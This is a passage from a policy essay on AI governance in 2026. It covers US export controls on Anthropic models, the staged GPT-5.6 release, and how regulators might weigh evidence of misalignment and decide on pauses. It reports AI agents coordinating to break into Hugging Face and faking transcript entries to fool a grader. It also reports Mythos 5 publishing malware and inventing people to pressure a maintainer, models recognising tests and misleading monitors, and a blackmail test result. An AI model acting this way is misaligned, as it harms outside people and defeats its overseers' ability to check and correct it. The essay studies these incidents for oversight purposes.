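Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June and soon held talks with them daily. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

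By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Lutnick's terms went well beyond the classifier. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

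*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, concludes that the department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. Anthropic already favoured government testing, so it's hard to know how much it would have offered anyway. But it was in a poor position to refuse demands while its best products were offline, and the dispute, which was over one bypass, ended with promises about models that did not yet exist.

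### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, before the Anthropic dispute was over, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

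OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20 and reported that Altman had told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the public got the model on 9 July. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. OpenAI also said the model fell short of the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The officials were evidently using a different standard, which they did not publish.

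The staged release was much less disruptive than the Anthropic order. It lasted 13 days, and no customer lost a tool already in use. But it only controlled who could buy access, so it could not have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What counts as an export

Lutnick's order rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An export normally means sending or taking one of these out of the United States. Copying Fable's weights to a server in London would therefore be an export by Anthropic, assuming the weights are a controlled item.

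A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so showing a controlled design to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to France. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

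The department can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, as it did here. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

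Ordinary use of a hosted model fits these definitions poorly. A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, while the model's weights stay on those servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as releasing the model's technology. When Commerce's export bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked that power.

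The order's breadth is also a problem. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including British and Canadian users. He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve, or which controlled items they would help anyone build. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on military intelligence grounds unprecedented.

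### The best case for the government's authority

The government's legal case is strongest for the model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control. Foreign employees who can open the weights plausibly receive a deemed export. But these employees weren't the people officials feared, and some may have been needed to fix the problem.

A more useful argument for the government is that the model's answers are themselves exports. If Fable writes working attack code for someone abroad, that code may be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. An article in Just Security argued more generally that a foreign adversary doesn't need the weights to benefit, because a chat window may be enough to obtain, say, code for a missile guidance system. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and most of what they produce has nothing to do with weapons. To defend a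 blanket ban on this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to block only the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

Commerce could also argue that access might amount to a slow release of the technology through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. That is a good reply on the text of the rule, but distillation may be a more practical threat than this analogy with software implies.

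The government's factual case is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Mayer Brown doubts the government's theory but accepts that the public record supports a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence. Even if Lutnick had barred only Russian and Chinese nationals, most users might still have lost access, because Anthropic would have had to work out which users those were.

No court has settled these legal questions. Anthropic complied and negotiated. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A stop of less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, and officials can then use the same legal theory again.

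### Why the order would be a poor tool against misalignment

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Fable 5 deceived anyone or pursued an aim of its own. The order therefore can't show how officials would handle ambiguous signs of misalignment, which are harder to demonstrate than a working jailbreak.

The order also restricted internal use only by employees' nationality, leaving Anthropic's American staff free to use both models and to train a successor. If it had been applied to a misaligned model, the order would have barred some of the researchers best able to investigate that model, while letting their American colleagues keep using it to build the next one.

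### Secret reasons and suspicion of punishment

Commerce showed that it could act on a frontier model in days, but it did so by skipping nearly everything that might have let outsiders check the decision. Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for the order, and Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to fix it and whether similar models would face similar treatment.

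On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, made much the same request in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the evidence was, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, what would get the order lifted and who would decide. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act. Lutnick's letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the order applied "until further notice", and he gave the company no finding to disprove or test to pass.

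Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks", and denied that a phone call had prompted it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not require review by other departments, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Anthropic says researchers at that centre have tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate, though they may have formed that view only after the order.

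According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. Because the programme is supposed to be voluntary, this statement supports the charge of de facto licensing better than anything in the letter.

Many observers suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The "supply chain risk" dispute began with Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded to the June order by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. In late August a federal judge struck down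 the Pentagon's designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

That ruling concerned a different department and a different law, so it doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against spite, because officials applied a similar concern to a company on better terms with the White House. But they took no action against GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He argued that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The public evidence fits a sincere security concern, retaliation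 or some of both. An official acting in good faith had good reason to publish a standard, because doing so would have made retaliation a less believable explanation.

### Customers and allies

The public evidence of harm to customers consists mostly of complaints. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted their letter, which said the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". The complaint is plausible because defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws they need to repair, but nobody has shown how many repairs the outage delayed. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that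 it could comply with such an order without shutting everyone out.

Abroad, the order became an argument against relying on American technology. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that many allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. In a memorandum a week before the order, the president had told US security agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system they depend on. The order then made Anthropic cut off a system that US allies depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". The State of AI reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode as a warning before the G7 summit.

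These are statements by politicians, some of whom already wanted home-grown AI, and they don't show that anyone switched. An essay in Lawfare reported that Chinese open-weight models had risen from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. An order that lasted 18 days can't explain most of that rise, but the rise does mean that foreign customers who lost confidence in American models had alternatives.

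## What counts as evidence that a system is misaligned

When US officials restricted Fable 5 in June, they could point to a particular trick and the code it produced. Evidence of misalignment is rarely that clear. Most of it comes from transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a task. A transcript of a model attacking a stranger's computer could mean that the model has dangerous aims, that it pursued its task too aggressively, or that somebody mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. Investigators studied an unusual number of such transcripts in the summer of 2026 and still don't fully agree on how to interpret them.

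### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the way the rules require, and agents stuck on these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but some found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of the unreleased prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

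According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. Early news reports said they were after the benchmark's answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to generate those themselves. They wrongly assumed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by a forbidden route. OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their answers and got full marks.

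At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the log showed one command while the machine ran another. The investigators found only small-scale tests of this faking, and in their reasoning the agents always named the grader as the target, never the human staff. That is only mildly reassuring, because a false log could mislead a government inspector just as well.

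OpenAI had some warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An agent gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and on 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted the experiments on 7 July. By the next evening the agents had set up a new message board. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI later revealed that agents had been using similar boards during training since May.

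### What the British institute and Anthropic found

On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* traced 19 unauthorised actions to 10 of 122 test runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. The unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

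Two days after that alert, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In the most serious, Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

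On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, milder incidents in which models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round paywalls or access tokens to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching the description.

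Detection therefore took between a few days and about seven months. AISI was quickest, but it discovered the problem only because of an alarm designed for ordinary data leaks. A regulator who waits for companies to report incidents will probably hear about some of them long after the model responsible has helped to build another one.

### Working out why a model did it

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, conceding that it had been too ready to treat the model's statements as proof of what the model believed. To investigate further, it used four kinds of evidence, each with a different weakness.

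Models usually write out their reasoning, and investigators can read this "chain of thought". It's the evidence they know best, but a model may leave things out or argue itself into a convenient conclusion. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. They judged that 79% probably did. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic had built to catch reckless behaviour. In a test, the monitor failed to flag this transcript because it accepted the claim that nothing was real.

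Investigators can also stop a transcript partway and question the model. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. The wording of a question also affects the answer, so a regulator would need to see the exact questions too.

Researchers can replay an edited transcript to test what a model does instead of relying on what it says. They replayed Mythos 5's transcript from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against the target just as often. An explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.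 A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since reading it.

AISI's researchers found something similar when they studied the incident in Britain. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary that the model keeps of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and fall outside the task, but even with all 16 it attacked every time. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked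 in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. An official who relied on interviewing the model would therefore learn very little about what it was going to do.

Examining a model's internals is in principle the best way past this problem, since it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. One of Anthropic's tools describes patterns of activity inside the model in a paragraph of plain English, and another measures how closely a pattern resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. Results from these tools "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. But the first tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and the second returns only single words with scores. Anthropic trusts these results less than the written reasoning. At present they could support a case for stopping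 a model, but an order based mainly on them would be hard to defend in court.

### Misaligned, over-eager or badly contained

Anthropic blames its four incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the agents coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task, and it believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that in recent internal tests with its own containment tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through them to reach outside resources without permission. UK AISI also thinks its agents were just trying to finish the task. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

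The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as carelessness. The agents divided up the work, and some sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the others. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, yet more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in. Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" and worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot". An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which could explain why they readily took orders from one another. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other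 circumstances, so Amodei's forecast goes well beyond the evidence.

All of these incidents fit the definition of misalignment used here, because the models acted in ways that their developers did not intend. Poor containment explains how the harm reached strangers, but not why the models attempted it. For a decision to pause, it matters more whether a model goes too far to complete a task or has a lasting aim of its own. Better instructions, tasks that can be completed and stronger barriers should reduce the danger from a model that goes too far, but a model with a lasting hidden aim might behave well until those barriers failed. Nobody has shown that any of the models in these incidents had such an aim.

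### Tests that wrongly reassure

Pre-release tests should have caught some of this. Testing for alignment is harder than testing for ability, because the tester has to find out what a model will do, not only what it can do. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls such tests "still nascent". Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was real and signs that it was simulated.

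Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked them which came from tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, not far below the human score of 0.92.

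By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to spoil experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues dropped GPT-6 Astra from their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in the same experiment, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. Models that suspect this generally behave better, and the researchers think this partly explains the improvement. They also built a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, and again found more of this awareness in Anthropic's newer models. A company that reports a falling rate of misbehaviour should therefore also report how often the model said it was in a test, because without that figure nobody can tell whether the model is safer or just better at recognising tests.

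Such tests matter most for internal use, where a misaligned model could damage the research meant to make its successors safe. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a study in which four models worked as coding assistants inside a mock AI lab. The study confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two of the Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research. These results are useful evidence about those four models in those tasks, but the July incidents happened despite clean results on Mythos 5's earlier tests.

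### Tests that wrongly alarm

The best-known alarming result came from a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company, along with emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. They knew of no such case in real use.

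However, the result should not be dismissed as play-acting. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) sorted the transcripts by what the model wrote about its situation. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Then, in the AISI incident, a model aimed deception at a real person without being asked to, which UK AISI had never seen before. This confirmed what staged tests had suggested, that models might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, although those tests could not show how often. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests in a 2026 follow-up, but those tests are now famous, and a model may do well on them partly because it recognises them.

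A simulation can also exaggerate misalignment if the model recognises it as one. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a fully simulated exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In every such case, the newer models had first said, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Attacking a fake company in a fake network may be harmless obedience, but Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says the test is fake. That seems the safer rule for starting an inquiry, but a regulator who stopped a model on such a result alone would sometimes punish a company for harmless behaviour by a model that had correctly identified a simulation.

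### The developer holds the evidence

Nearly all the evidence described so far is stored on the developers' own computers, and the developer loses most if a regulator orders a pause. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a technical account of each new model. These are valuable but can include only what the company looked for and recognised. A minister who had relied on Anthropic's July explanation would have asked for better network controls and taken no action on the model.

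Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected the opposite bias, that the companies were advertising how powerful their products are. That theory doesn't fit the facts very well, because Hugging Face had itself detected the break-in to its systems, and a government institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. Honest error and incomplete searching are more worrying than fabrication, because they don't require bad faith and are harder to notice.

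Employees can fill some gaps in the evidence, since they may know of a troubling result that was left out of published reports or a warning that managers overruled. California's transparency law protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But one employee usually knows only part of what happened, and may be unable to hand over transcripts lawfully. A whistleblower helps a deciding body mainly by telling it which documents to demand. None of the incidents above seems to have been revealed by a whistleblower.

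The Hugging Face inquiry is the best example so far of what an outside investigation can and can't do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes bringing in METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, spoke with nine researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They praised the staff's openness. But OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact anything not already public. The investigators could not run the prototype that had led the attack.

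The investigators also had too many transcripts for a human team to read in the time available, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Any government investigating a similar incident would also have to choose between relying on a model that might mislead it and leaving many of the transcripts unread.

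A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents and submit the worst to independent inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Anthropic gave METR wider terms for its own four cases. METR had an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff were free to share confidential information. Embedding evaluators in companies would make such access permanent. These arrangements still depend on the company's consent, which is least likely when the company has the most to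 hide.

### Who has to prove what

Both the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act require the regulator to show that a model is dangerous. This protects developers from orders based on rumour or a grudge, and courts are used to reviewing such decisions. But the regulator doesn't have the evidence it needs. The Hugging Face investigators published their findings on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If the commerce secretary had issued a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on the day of the disclosure, only nine days would have remained when the findings came out, and they still did not cover how the behaviour arose.

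The alternative is to make the developer show that the next step is safe. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. It begins with a specific claim, for example that staff can use a certain model for coding without serious harm to anyone outside the company. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and lists the assumptions, so that a reviewer can see which of them, if false, would invalidate the argument. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

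*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sets out several arguments that an AI developer could make, including that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it would not try. The argument from weakness is becoming less convincing for the strongest models of 2026. The claim that a model would not try depends on the alignment tests and readings of internals that developers themselves distrust. Safeguards are easier to check, because a reviewer can have experts and other models attack them and count the failures. A credible safety case today would therefore have to rest mainly on containment and monitoring, and assume that the model may misbehave.

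The strongest objection to safety cases is that they turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called that document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company under pressure to launch could easily write a similarly poor safety case. Regulators could also demand too much. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is aligned, so a regulator who required such proof would in effect be imposing a ban.

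The burden of proof could instead depend on what has already happened. Normally the government would have to show danger. After a defined incident, such as a model attacking outsiders without instructions, the developer would have to show that it understood the cause and had contained the risk before it could continue the activity concerned. The developer would then have a reason to open its files, since delay would hold up its work. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to argue that replacing the software store was enough before it restarted its experiments on 7 July, and a reviewer might have asked why the agents had been using the store to talk to each other. But the rule would also give companies a reason not to search their transcripts. It would work only alongside a legal duty to monitor and report, with penalties large enough that a company would lose more by missing an incident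 than by finding one.

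## How strong the suspicion must be before a pause is worth its cost

Someone must decide how much suspicion justifies a pause, whether the government has to show danger or the developer has to show safety. Proof that a model is misaligned would probably come too late, but a regulator who acted on every odd transcript would stop a lot of harmless work. Simple arithmetic gives a provisional threshold and shows which unknown matters most.

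### A simple rule

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerously misaligned, and L the loss if it causes a disaster. A pause costs C whether or not the system is misaligned. If it is, the pause lowers the chance of disaster by d, for example because researchers use the time to find the fault. If a pause would lower that chance from 50% to 40%, then d is 0.1.

On average, the pause avoids a loss of p × d × L. It is worth its cost when

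p × d × L > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ (d × L). Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, a pause costs 2, and d is 0.1. The threshold is then 2 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 2%. The choice of units doesn't matter, only the assumption that the disaster is 500 times as bad as the pause. These numbers are illustrative, and later sections look at what a pause really costs and what the time gained can achieve.

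A government considering a pause is weighing a delay against a catastrophe, so it doesn't need to meet a criminal court's standard of proof, which a 2% suspicion would never satisfy. Pauses on release, internal use and training each need their own calculation, because d and C differ between them. For instance, d is close to zero for a ban on release if the fear is that a model is corrupting its successor's training data.

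### What a test adds

Suppose officials initially suspect there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned. Their test flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be misaligned, and the test would flag 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound models. A flagged model would therefore have a 40 in 135 chance of being misaligned, or about 30%. Of the 865 models not flagged, ten would be misaligned, or about 1.2%.

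With the threshold at 2%, officials should pause after an alarm and let the work continue after a clean result. About seven in ten of those pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, and officials should expect criticism for them. Pausing only after an alarm is still better than pausing every time. Across 1,000 cases, it would avoid 4,000 units of expected loss at a cost of 270, while pausing every time would avoid 5,000 at a cost of 2,000.

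The conclusion changes if the model can recognise the test and behave well during it. If the test then catches only 20% of misaligned models, 40 of the 50 pass, along with 855 sound ones. A clean result leaves a suspicion of about 4.5%, still well above the threshold. Officials should pause whatever the result, so the test doesn't help them decide. With these numbers, a test must catch about 65% of misaligned models before a clean result lowers the suspicion below 2%. After the incidents of summer 2026, nobody should assume that a test is that good.

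A second alarm from a fully independent test as accurate as the first would raise the suspicion from 30% to about 77%. A second alarm from the same test would raise it much less, because if the first alarm was false, whatever caused it would probably cause another.

### The least known number

The threshold is very sensitive to d. The table keeps L at 1,000 and C at 2 and shows what officials should do at each of the four levels of suspicion above.

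| d | Threshold | Before testing (5%) | After an alarm (30%) | After a clean result (1.2%) | After a clean result if the model can hide (4.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 0.1 | 2% | Pause | Pause | Continue | Pause |
| 0.01 | 20% | Continue | Pause | Continue | Continue |
| 0.005 | 40% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |

Two officials could therefore agree on how suspicious a model is and still disagree about pausing, because one expects the researchers to find the fault and the other does not. Public argument is mostly about p, although d affects the result just as much and people know less about it.

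In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) values a month's pause by multiplying the protection that researchers gain in that month by the danger that still lies ahead, then subtracting the danger of keeping the current model running in the meantime. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds exposure to the current model, and its value is negative. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

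Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. If development continues at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A month of ordinary safety research reduces all later danger by about 8.3%, so a pause at the start is well worth taking. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is little further AI progress left to make safer. If the company spends the pause serving customers instead of doing safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile more than a month earlier.

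The 8.3% is an assumption. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which roughly matches a judgement by the AI Futures Project about a regime of safety cases. A regulator can use the scenario to see what d depends on, but not to estimate its value.

### Why waiting can pay below the threshold

The simple rule treats a pause as a single decision made on today's evidence. If more evidence is coming and the next step cannot be undone, waiting has a further benefit, because the government can still decide against that step after learning more. Economists call this benefit option value.

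Suppose the suspicion is only 1.5%, too low to justify a full pause, and a company wants to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back. Officials could hold the release for a few weeks, at a cost of 0.2 units, while they run the better of the two tests. An alarm would raise the suspicion to about 11%, and they would then order the full pause. Counting the cost of false alarms, this plan gains about 0.8 units on average, which is better than releasing at once or ordering the full pause immediately. In this example, the short hold is worthwhile at any suspicion above about 0.5%, a quarter of the threshold for the full pause.

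The gain disappears if the model can evade the test or the company can reverse the release cheaply. At a detection rate of 20%, the hold costs more than it saves. If the release is cheap to reverse, officials could allow it, run the test and withdraw the model if the test found a problem. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June, so option value is a weaker argument against launching a hosted model than against publishing weights. But withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo what it did while it was available, and a successor may already have learned from that model.

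Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a full economic model on this idea in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Businesses in many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society gradually learns that the technology is safe. A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the current chance of disaster times the chance of being stuck times the loss from being stuck. This is the same logic as p × d × L, except that the suspicion falls over time.

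In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology grows faster, the plan takes almost 60 years, because the damage would grow with the technology's abilities. This surprising result is a counterexample to the claim that a more powerful technology is always worth adopting sooner.

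But Acemoglu and Lensman studied adoption across the economy, not training. They also assumed that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they conceded that early use might teach people more. The assumption matters for AI because switching off a suspect model everywhere would stop some of the learning that makes waiting worthwhile.

### Short renewable pauses and open-ended ones

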